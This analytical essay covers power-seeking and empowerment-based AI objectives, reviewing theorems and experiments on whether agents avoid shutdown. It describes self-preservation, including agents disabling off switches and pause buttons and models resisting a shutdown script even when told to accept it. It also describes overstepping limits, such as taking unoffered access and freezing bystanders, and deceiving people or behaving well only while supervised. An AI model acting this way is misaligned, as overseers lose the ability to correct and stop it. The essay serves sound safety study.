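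In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives the agent a goal of its own, which may differ from the reward its designers used. They then consider every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been the best possible. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent got a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit its training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

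Suppose the trained agent faces a new situation in which it can either shut down or continue and reach nine states it never saw in training, each of which it can visit repeatedly. Training did not involve these states, so we can swap the reward of any of them with that of shutdown and the goal will still fit the training. If the agent is patient enough, at least nine in ten of the goals that fit will favour avoiding shutdown. With n such states, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

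Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, because the agent can't return to it, but the agent can collect the rewards of other states repeatedly. If the agent reaches one of the nine states at its second step and stays there, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the repeated rewards are together worth nine times as much as a single one at the first step. Shutdown is then the best choice only if its reward is at least nine times that of every such state.

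This proof assumes that all rewards are zero or positive. An agent that loses a point at every step, like the one that had to put a can in a bin, might choose to shut down if it had no quicker way to stop losing points. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it encountered in training.

The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that the agent's goal is chosen at random from the goals that fit its training. The CoinRun agent carried over a simple pattern, running to the end of the level, rather than attaching random rewards to unfamiliar states. An agent that had learned to stop when told to might carry over that pattern too. CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong pattern, but how likely this is depends on how training works, which the theorem leaves out.

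*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could make matters worse. If an agent already has a broad goal that people wouldn't approve of, and knows that its supervisors will penalise bad behaviour, it will behave well for as long as it expects to be penalised. Its good behaviour earns high rewards, which reinforce the goal that led to the behaviour. Once the agent notices that training is over, it can seek power more openly. The argument is informal and applies only to agents that understand their situation and have already acquired such a goal. But it means that good behaviour under supervision can't by itself show that training has removed the goal.

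### Positions that power cannot rank

Tarsney asks how much we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. In his model, the agent chooses among positions in a decision tree, each of which lets it bring about certain outcomes with certain probabilities. It maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probability. Its goal is random. Each outcome is equally likely to be the one it values, and it could have any set of values except indifference to everything.

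If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely to choose the first. If the extra options would help with any goal, as money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose the first.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts that such results are interesting, because if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent may accept some loss or risk to gain more power. They apply to survival too, since a living agent can usually, by doing nothing, bring about whatever would have happened if it had died. But he concedes that real choices are seldom this simple, because almost every action rules something out.

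Our ten-state example is one of the harder comparisons. The agent can't choose shutdown once it has gone to the hub, so we had to exchange labels before the nine states could contain a copy of the one. Tarsney shows that after such an exchange, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not always more likely.

In his counterexample, there are three possible outcomes, and the third always has a one-sixth chance. If the agent goes up, the first outcome has a one-half chance and the second a one-third chance. If it goes down, it can choose between two lotteries. One gives the first outcome a one-third chance and the second one-half, while the other gives them one-sixth and two-thirds. Going down therefore offers more options, including a copy of the upper lottery with the first two outcomes swapped. But both lower lotteries make the second outcome more likely and the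 first less likely than going up does. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will go up and one that prefers the second will go down, so an agent with random preferences is equally likely to do either.

In other cases we can't say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one in four, which leaves each of the others at one in twelve.

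| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent content with every outcome but one | Content for certain | Content with probability 11/12 |
| Agent content with only one outcome | Content with probability 1/9 | Content with probability 1/4 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants protection against it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know.

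Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. But an agent still has to consider what it risks by seeking such power. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. To justify trying, an agent needs more than a 20% chance of success if its present prospects are worth 0.2, and more than a 95% chance if they are worth 0.95. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence would be more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a real chance of controlling everything than that of an AI living among many others of similar strength.

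An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person's power limits another's. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

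### Useful, pursued and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the move from the second premise of Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument to its conclusion hides a gap. He distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

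Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money and influence, but very few seek control over everyone. To support the third claim, we would have to show that machines would want power so much, and care so little about its effects on people, that they would accept this result.

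A defender could answer that Thorstad doesn't rob banks because he has good values, and that the worry is about machines that lack them. Thorstad replies that a machine would need to be badly misaligned for this worry to apply. A machine that slightly overvalued green tea would have the wrong goals, but we wouldn't expect it to overthrow humanity. He grants that agents have learned wrong goals in simple games, but doubts that more capable systems with broad training would go wrong so badly. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model could tell right from wrong in this case, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long task in which nobody asked the question.

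Thorstad's objections to the theorem are stronger. One is that the theorem concerns agents that avoid shutdown, and an agent can do that without wanting to control anyone. Avoiding shutdown would make a machine that was trying to disempower humanity hard to stop, but it doesn't explain why the machine would try. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but adds that disempowering people might close off some options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

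Thorstad's next objection, which resembles the room with the light dial, replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states. The agent can move freely among them but never leave, and it only counts sheep there. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the hub still leads to nine, about 99% of permutations favour Dreamland. If the count predicts behaviour, we can make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland to go to. But if an intelligent agent would see that counting sheep is much the same as being switched off, the number of states doesn't predict its behaviour, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

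The best reply is probably to accept that agents would know Dreamland isn't real, and to count only the differences between states that are likely to matter to an agent's goal. If the goal is about the outside world, all the states of Dreamland count as the same, because the agent can't affect the outside world from any of them. It can't do so after shutdown either, whereas staying on may let it do many things that matter to its goal. The conclusion then still holds, but it depends on an assumption about which goals machines will have, rather than on a count of all possible goals.

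Thorstad also denies that permuting an agent's values shows what it could easily have wanted. He uses himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but there are many other crimes he might commit against her, and most permutations of his values would favour one of them. It doesn't follow that he was ever likely to become a criminal, or that a longer list of crimes would make it more likely. Similarly, a machine may accept shutdown because its training reliably produces that attitude.

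This is a good reason not to treat nine in ten as a probability. But Thorstad's example relies on an upbringing that reliably teaches people not to rob old ladies, and it is disputed whether AI training is as reliable. Tarsney takes a middle position. He thinks it is unclear how hard it will be to give machines suitable goals, and he doesn't claim that their goals will be close to random. But he adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. The theorems support the claim that power is useful for many goals, but to judge how likely machines are to pursue it, and how far they would go, we need evidence about the goals that training produces.

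### What an agent does with its options

An agent that seeks power only as a means would use it differently from one with an option drive. Suppose the agent in the ten-state example can also wait in the hub for as long as it likes. From there it can go to any of the nine end states or stay, so its one-step empowerment is log2 10, or about 3.3 bits. In every end state its empowerment is zero. An agent driven only by empowerment would wait in the hub forever. An agent with some other goal would go through the hub to the state it wanted and give up all its other options.

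If such an agent valued shutdown most, it would never go to the hub. Its goal also determines which options are worth pursuing. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can go to a place that leads to three end states, or take a more direct route to a place that leads to only two of them. With random rewards, the first place has more POWER (the average-success measure), at 3/4 compared with 2/3. But going there is a detour unless the agent wants the third state, so two-thirds of goals favour the place with less POWER. An agent that valued options for themselves would go to the first place whatever else it wanted.

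The two kinds of agent also differ once a goal is secure. If an agent wants power only as a means to its goal, and its chance of success is already 99.9%, even absolute power can add only 0.1 percentage points, so a small drawback should deter it from seeking more. Once the coffee is on the table and the robot knows it, it has no further use for control unless it also has an option drive.

However, some goals can never be fully secured. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more resources, and one that has to keep a patient healthy must prepare for what may happen next year. Even a robot that has already fetched the coffee might check again that the cup is there. If any of these machines kept accumulating control, we couldn't tell from that alone whether it also had a drive for options.

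A better test would give a machine a limited task, let it confirm that the task was complete, and then offer it a small reward for handing back any control it had gained. A machine that had sought control only to complete the task should accept. If it refused, it might have an option drive, but it might also have another, unknown goal or a habit from training of keeping whatever had helped it before.

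## An AI that maximises its own options, and one that maximises ours

We can use the definition of empowerment to calculate much of how a machine with an option drive would treat an off switch, a supervisor or other people around it. Suppose an AI agent has no motive except its own empowerment.

### The off switch and the gate

A machine that has been shut down has zero bits of empowerment, as does the dead prey in Klyubin and colleagues' predator example. An agent that maximises its own empowerment will therefore avoid shutdown whenever staying on would let it bring about at least two outcomes that it can tell apart.

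Even a risk of shutdown reduces the agent's empowerment. On the open grid, with a horizon of five steps, it can reach 61 cells, which is 5.93 bits. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an overseer will switch it off before it moves, whatever it plans to do. Its empowerment drops by a tenth, to 5.34 bits. Disabling the switch would add 0.59 bits, whereas one more reachable cell would add only 0.02. A switch that only the agent could press would also add 0.02 bits, because being off would count as a 62nd outcome, even though the agent would never press it.

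If the overseer only pauses the agent for three steps, two steps remain within its horizon, and it can still reach 13 cells (3.70 bits). A pause of five steps or more leaves it with zero bits, the same as destruction. An agent with a short horizon would therefore resist a brief pause as firmly as a permanent shutdown, unless its designer made it sum its empowerment over a longer period.

Other people's decisions affect the agent even if they never touch the switch. Suppose the agent is at a gate and can either ask for it to open or stay silent, and its sensor reports only whether the gate is open. If the gate opens on every request, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. Now suppose an overseer refuses half of the requests, and the agent can't predict which. A closed gate may then mean either that the agent stayed silent or that the overseer refused. The agent's choices convey the most information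 to its sensor if it asks 40% of the time. The gate is then open 20% of the time, so the sensor reading has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The overseer's decisions account for 0.40 bits of that, which leaves the agent with 0.32 bits of empowerment.

The overseer may have good reasons for refusing, but the agent treats her judgement as noise. If it discovered that she agrees by day and refuses by night, it would have 1 bit by day and none by night, an average of 0.5 bits. It would gain 0.18 bits just by learning to predict her, even though she agreed no more often than before. It would gain the remaining 0.5 bits if she always agreed, or if somebody replaced her with a button.

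This result depends on what the agent can sense. If it can also hear her refuse, it can always distinguish the result of asking from the result of staying silent, so it has 1 bit of empowerment however often she refuses. A designer could therefore make an agent more tolerant of refusals by letting it perceive them. But its empowerment would then come from getting an answer, whether yes or no, and it might ask repeatedly.

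People who comply add to the agent's options, as the manager's assistants did. An agent that maximised its own empowerment would therefore benefit from making people more predictable. It could do this by paying them, explaining clearly what it needs, or asking only for things they are glad to do. It could also threaten or deceive them. The agent would favour whichever method worked most reliably, and the formula for empowerment includes no penalty for threats or deception.

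### What would hold such an agent back

An agent that looks five steps ahead won't set out to disable a switch ten steps away, because it can't foresee the benefit. It may also miss a plan that first reduces its control and later increases it, as the bridge-builder might have. But this restraint comes from a lack of ability, and developers usually try to make agents look further ahead. A very long horizon makes ordinary places look alike, as it did in the maze, but shutdown stays at zero bits however far the agent looks.

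A designer can also limit the drive to breaking ties. Taken literally, the "everything else being equal" in Klyubin and colleagues' maxim means that an agent considers its empowerment only when choosing between actions that serve its main goal equally well. If that goal includes shutting down on request, the drive doesn't affect whether the agent shuts down. But exact ties are rare in a complicated world, so a designer who wants the drive to be useful will be tempted to give it a little weight against the main goal. A large enough gain in options could then outweigh an order to shut down.

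Diminishing returns should make the agent cautious, as they did the nurse with her savings. An agent with a million possible outcomes has about 20 bits of empowerment. Suppose it could try to double the number of outcomes, but would be shut down for good if it failed. It could gain 1 bit or lose 20, so it should try only if its chance of success is above about 95%.

However, control over people needn't have diminishing returns. Each assistant added 2 bits regardless of how many the manager already had. If an agent with ten obedient assistants could try to control a thousand, success would take it from 20 bits to 2,000, so any chance of success above 1% would justify the risk of shutdown. The logarithm therefore does little to deter an agent from seeking control over people, which is the case that causes the most worry.

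The agent can also lose options by getting rid of people. If only the overseer can open the gate, she adds 0.32 bits to the agent's empowerment even though she refuses half of its requests, because without her it would have zero. People who can do many things that the agent can't add much more, as long as they respond to it. But this protects people only while they are useful, and the overseer would be only an obstacle once the agent could open the gate by itself.

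### Sharing the drive with someone else

One way to make such an agent better company is to give it a stake in somebody else's empowerment. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, did this for a companion in a computer game, a character that accompanies the player but that the player doesn't control. In their simple dungeon game, the player, the companion and some enemies take turns to move, shoot or wait. The companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

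0.5 E(player) + 0.2 E(companion) + 0.3 E(transfer),

where the first two terms are the empowerment of the player and of the companion, and the last is the companion's influence on what the player will perceive. The researchers found the weights by experiment and used a horizon of two turns.

As long as the player's empowerment had any weight, the companion shot enemies that were about to kill the player, even when they were no danger to the companion. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of a room and avoided corridors, which offer fewer ways to move. With enough weight on the transfer term, the companion followed the player through the corridor and mostly kept to the diagonal squares beside the player, where it was close but not in the way.

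At first, the companion protected the player only if its horizon was longer than the number of hits the player could still take, because an injured character in this game can do as much as a healthy one until it dies. The researchers solved this by making characters' actions less reliable as their health declined.

The companion also tended to avoid the player's line of fire, because an armed player might shoot it. The researchers therefore made the companion ignore any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. They consider some trust of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. A designer could use the same correction for an off switch, since an agent that leaves human shutdown out of its calculations has no reason to prevent it. But the agent would then wrongly assume that nobody will shut it down, so it might start jobs that become dangerous if somebody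 stops it halfway.

When enemies threatened both of them, the companion first saved itself and let the player take a hit, then rescued the player. But if the next hit would have killed the player, the companion sacrificed itself. Guckelsberger and colleagues chose the weights to produce this order of priorities. They also designed each scenario, and they describe what happened without counting successes over many games.

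An agent can also be open to influence without having another agent's empowerment as a goal. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. It measures plasticity in the same way as empowerment, but in the opposite direction, and shows that the two are in tension.

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons ten times, so its presses can carry at most 10 bits. If it follows an instruction every time, all 10 bits come from whoever gives the instructions. If it ignores the instructions, all 10 can come from the agent. An agent trained to maximise its effective empowerment, which depends on what it actually does, would therefore have a reason to ignore instructions. Capacity depends instead on what the agent could do, so an agent that always obeys keeps its full capacity as long as it could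 disobey. A drive for capacity is compatible with obedience, but not with being made unable to disobey.

### Putting the person's options first

The laws in Isaac Asimov's stories require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes three quantities that a robot could calculate instead: the person's empowerment, the person's influence over the robot, and the robot's own empowerment. A robot could then avoid injuring someone without understanding what "harm" means, since an injury usually reduces what a person can do.

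Cannell makes the more ambitious proposal of building AI systems, possibly far more capable than people, whose sole aim is to empower us. His argument relies on instrumental convergence. If options help with almost any long-term goal, an AI doesn't need a detailed model of our values, because it can give us options and let us use them as we like. In his view, this AI would differ from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises, so research on either would help build the other.

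Cannell admits that people would find it very hard to tell the two kinds of AI apart by what they said or did. Both would begin by gaining power for themselves, because they would need it for whatever they did later.

The argument also has a gap. Options help an agent with its goals because it chooses ones it can use, but an AI that collects options for a person may choose ones that are no use to her, like the assistant that gave its user a board of switches and blocked all her goals. Instrumental convergence implies that a person would want to be empowered in some sense, but not that she would want more empowerment as measured in bits.

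AI assistants are usually built to infer a person's goal from her behaviour and then help her reach it, which works badly if they infer the wrong goal. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, Du and colleagues (2020) had the assistant increase the person's control instead. Empowerment is hard to compute, so they measured how widely the final states were spread when actions were random as a substitute, as Heitzig and Potham (2025) explain in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. In a user study, the assistant made people better at landing a simulated spacecraft. One weakness of the substitute is that gusts of wind would also spread out the final states without giving the pilot any control.

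In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) estimated effective empowerment with neural networks that learn which states tend to follow which actions. This let them test the objective with simulated people in larger worlds, including a version of the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*, where their assistant did better than earlier methods.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis and colleagues, applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Finishing a predictable line takes no choice away from her and brings her sooner to a point where what she types makes a difference. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a comparison system 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.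 The study was small, and people may just like an assistant that interrupts them less. Still, the result is reasonable for a method that needs only existing text, without user ratings.

### When helping one person harms another

All these assistants serve one person at a time. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, examined how such help affects a bystander in the same space. Their worlds are 5-by-5 grids with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, then get a new one. In one version, the assistant's reward was the user's effective empowerment over three steps. In the other, the assistant inferred the user's goal and was rewarded for helping the user reach it. The bystander's empowerment did not affect the reward in either version.

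Yang and colleagues say an assistant disempowers the bystander if she has less empowerment over the whole episode than she would with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered her.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
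|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because the user never needed to reach that corner. The assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when she tried to move near the user.

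The power to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals froze her because it treated her movements as interference. The calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze her.

These percentages count any loss of empowerment, however small. If an assistant affected the bystander purely by chance, it would lower her empowerment in about half of the layouts and raise it in the other half. Rates between 43% and 61% are therefore roughly what we would expect from an assistant that ignores her. They show that harm is common, but not that this kind of help tends to cause it. The 96% is much stronger evidence of such a tendency.

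The random assistant is also an odd baseline. When it can freeze the bystander, it will sometimes do so by accident, which makes it easier for the trained assistant to compare well. This may help explain why the rate fell to 27% when the assistant that maximised empowerment gained that ability.

A further test produced clearer evidence against maximising one user's empowerment. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts where people had to pick up a key before they could enter a goal. The researchers then rewarded it for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It raised the bystander's reward but significantly reduced the user's.

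Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on whose assistant it is. A hospital might well accept a slower robot that keeps out of patients' way, but someone who has bought a personal assistant might not. Yang and colleagues point out that we have no rule for how to weight the two people. An assistant would also have to know what every bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic as their number grows.

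### When a person doesn't want more options

Maximising someone's options can go wrong even if nobody else is present. Byrnes objects to Cannell's proposal on the grounds that a person may not want more options. The nurse's expensive dinner reduces her options, and so would giving her savings to her sister or promising to stay in a job for five years. An AI that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to discourage all three.

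It might even block them. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained an assistant to increase the number of states that another agent could reach. It learned to open a door for the other agent. But with too short a horizon, it blocked the way into a narrow tunnel that led to the reward the other agent wanted, because there are few places to go in a tunnel. A longer horizon solved the problem, because the assistant then counted the states beyond the tunnel. It wouldn't help with the dinner, because the dinner doesn't lead to extra options.

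Cannell accepts that an AI of this kind would try to persuade people to care more about their future options, and might eventually change their minds more directly. He thinks such changes would probably be in our long-term interest, because options help us get whatever we come to want. But on this view, wanting a dinner is a mistake to outgrow. If the nurse saves to enjoy her money one day, an adviser who always recommends waiting has misunderstood why she saves.

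Maximising her empowerment doesn't imply that the AI should offer options and never stand in the way of a choice. A defender could add this as a separate rule, and it would be a good one.

### An objective with goals and more than one person

Heitzig and Potham's objective deals with some of these problems by measuring whether people can attain goals. It bases a person's power on how the robot will actually behave, so she counts as able to buy a dinner only if the robot would let her. A robot that blocked every choice that used up options would therefore reduce her power immediately. This partly answers Byrnes, but the robot still doesn't know which goal she has. It counts the goals she could attain and, other things being equal, favours keeping them all within her reach. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals are likely and gives them more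 weight. It would then be partly an assistant that infers goals, with some of the same risks.

To combine the power of several people, they use

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξ I),

where the sum is over all the people concerned, I is each person's individual power in bits, and ξ is a positive number that sets how much the robot dislikes inequality. People with little power contribute most to the sum, so the robot gains most by helping them.

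Suppose a user and a bystander have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. Their terms sum to ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If the robot takes away the bystander's only bit, her term rises to 1. The sum is then above 1 and P is negative, however much power the user gains. A robot that maximised their total number of bits would take the bystander's bit if that gave the user 2 more.

This protection weakens as the number of people grows. Suppose there are two users and the bystander, each with 1 bit, so the sum starts at 1.5. Taking the bystander's bit raises her term to 1, but if each user ends up with more than 2 bits, their terms add up to less than ½, so the total falls and the robot would accept the trade. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to k others, who also start with 1 bit each, can outweigh the loss of one person's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect that bit against gains to eight billion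 people, ξ would have to be about 33, and the robot would then give almost no weight to anyone except those with the least power.

The full objective also covers the future, giving a higher score to steady power than to power that swings between high and low, and to reliable power than to uncertain power. The robot takes high-scoring actions more often, but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure is likely to miss something important about power, and maximising any imperfect measure is risky.

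### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham work out what this objective implies in several small models. The robot would not offer as many options as possible, because people make more mistakes when they have many to choose from. It would also ask people to confirm some of their orders. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of getting what she wants by 1%. Her capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it should ask once. (The 2025 paper says it would ask twice in what looks like the same case, but the formula in the 2026 paper supports asking once.) Empowerment doesn't account for such mistakes, so an assistant that maximised it would have no reason to ask.

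The robot would also make binding promises about how it will respond to people, since they can plan better if they know what it will do. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham strengthen this incentive by having the robot assume that people expect the worst from it unless it has promised otherwise. They don't claim this assumption is realistic, but it gives the robot a reason to label its buttons truthfully without having to guess what anyone wants.

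Less reassuringly, a robot that maximises a person's options may disable its own off switch. A working pause button gives her one more yes-or-no choice, worth 1 bit, but she loses the robot's help whenever she presses it. If that help is worth 10 bits and she pauses the robot in a fraction p of the steps, the expected loss is about 10p bits, so the robot should leave the button working only if p is below roughly 10%. In a simulation where the person had 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without, the limit was about one step in eleven. A button that destroys the robot ends its help permanently, and the robot would disable it in most of the cases considered.

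By the same approximation, if the help were worth 100 bits, the robot would disable the pause button once it expected her to use it more than about 1% of the time. The more helpful the robot estimates itself to be, the lower this threshold is. That estimate may be wrong, which is one of the main reasons for having a pause button, and a robot that greatly overestimated its helpfulness would be the most likely to disable the button. A designer could prevent this with a fixed requirement that the button always work, but then the safety would come from that requirement and not from the objective.

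Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to follow useful social norms and share resources fairly evenly. But it might deceive people about one another. For example, if drivers would all be better off believing that everyone else is patient, the robot would have a reason to encourage that belief even if it were false. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs to reduce this incentive.

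There has been little testing so far. In the 2025 paper, a simulated person in a small grid was shut behind a locked door, and the robot didn't know where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. That is encouraging, especially the last step, but a robot that maximised her empowerment would probably have done the same, because the open door let her reach more cells. The grid didn't include a bystander, a long menu or an off switch, which are the cases where the two objectives should differ.

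### Whether the AI gains power by serving us

Heitzig and Potham's objective neither rewards nor penalises the robot for having power. They acknowledge that the robot might gain more power than the people it helps. For example, if it did research and told someone everything it discovered, it might still be the only one able to understand some of the results. They also expect the robot to protect its own existence, because it is useful. They say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people gain power as well.

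A more general difficulty is that capability, as they define it, depends only on how likely a person is to attain her goals, not on who does the work. If a robot holds all her money and reliably buys whatever she asks for, she has as much individual power as if she held the money herself. She may even have more, because the robot makes fewer mistakes. The objective therefore can't distinguish a powerful person from a person with a powerful and obedient servant, although the second is in a much weaker position if the servant stops obeying.

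As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose having the robot assume a small chance at every step that it will stop working or turn against people. Suppose a person can be certain of attaining any of three goals by herself, or any of four through the robot. With their preferred weight on reliability, relying on the robot is better only while the chance that it has failed is below about 13%. If the assumed chance of failure is 1% a step, the cumulative chance passes that threshold after 15 steps, so a far-sighted robot would do better to teach her to manage alone. If the assumed chance is one in a million, the robot has good reason to keep the money. How much control the robot ends up with therefore depends heavily on the chance of failure its designer has it assume.

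## What current AI agents show

A language-model agent is a program that reads text and acts by writing commands for other software to run. Developers train a neural network to continue text written mostly by people, then train it further by rewarding good results on tasks. Some of these agents have taken access that nobody offered them, and some have worked around a script that was about to shut them down.

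Suppose an AI agent is updating a shop's stock records and copies down a password for the payroll system. It might do this because it needs something from payroll to finish its job. It may be continuing a familiar kind of story in which a clever machine escapes its limits. Training may have rewarded it for collecting passwords because they were often useful. Or it may have an option drive, and value access to payroll whether or not it has a use for it.

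### What each explanation predicts

Training can lead an agent to treat a means as something like an end. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a simple game. In levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A key is an option to open a chest, so the agent gathered options that it didn't use. An agent with an option drive would also value a ladder or a map, but we have no reason to think this one would have gone out of its way for either, because it had learned to collect keys in particular.

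The explanations can also overlap. Many people like to choose even when they gain nothing by it, and a model trained on their writing might acquire the same preference, which would be a drive for options learned by imitation. To tell the explanations apart, we have to see how far the behaviour extends beyond the cases that could have produced it.

| Explanation | Once the task is complete | If told clearly that shutdown comes first | If offered access that can't help |
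|---|---|---|---|
| Means to the task | Stops gathering access | Complies | Won't pay for it |
| Imitation of human text | Does what a character in such a story would do | Complies, unless the scene calls for a rebel | Pays if the character would |
| Habit rewarded in training | Carries on in familiar settings | Complies if training rewarded compliance | Pays only for familiar kinds of access |
| Option drive | Keeps gathering access | Resists, unless another motive is stronger | Pays, even for unfamiliar kinds |

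The row for means assumes that the agent's task includes following its user's instructions. Russell's coffee robot wouldn't comply.

### Estimating an agent's control from its record

Song and colleagues used their text-based estimates of effective empowerment to study agents on WebArena, which has working copies of websites where agents do tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. They compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On a code-hosting site, a discussion forum and a shop's administration pages, models with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. This relation did not appear on the shop's public pages, perhaps because tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

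When the researchers pooled their WebArena results, the correlation was only 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in rank. Simpler measures of variety in the agents' behaviour did worse, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.16. The estimates therefore provide some information about ability, but four models are a small sample, and the high correlations on single sites don't hold in comparisons across sites.

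A high estimate can also come from activity unrelated to the task. On the forum, the Qwen model left the test copy for outside addresses in 43 of 106 runs. More than half of the visits were to the real version of the same forum, and the researchers attributed the behaviour largely to confusion. These visits raised the model's estimate because its actions led to many different pages.

A customer-service test with three Qwen models of different sizes had a similar result. The estimate rose with model size in the airline version, where the models passed roughly 30% of the tasks, but fell with model size in the retail version, where they passed 3% to 7%. The smaller models invented invalid commands that each produced a different error message, and the method counted this variety as influence.

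Song and colleagues also looked at a case that they connect with power-seeking. They changed the shop's administration site so that agents had to find a username and password on another page and use them to log in. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, but never without that memory. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects errors in the method. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which makes sense, since a correct username gives no access without the password.

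The method therefore identified the moment when an agent gained access, although nobody had specified that logging in mattered. It couldn't show why the agent logged in. In this case the agent had to log in to do its errands, but an agent that valued access for its own sake would have typed the same characters, reached the same pages and received the same estimate.

The measure also varies with the model's ability. In a small grid world, the estimate fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 when the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting. This surely made the model worse at finding its way, but there is no reason to think it reduced any preference for having options.

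In an appendix, Song and colleagues say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power, and they suggest using the estimates for preliminary screening. That seems right, as long as the screeners know that the estimates leave out unused options and indirect influence. For example, an agent that talked an administrator into trusting it might not stand out.

### Tests of resistance to shutdown

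Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, ran the best-known test of whether models resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to request each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would run a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

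The researchers then added instructions to accept shutdown. Resistance dropped to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to accept shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and 2% of the time when told that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

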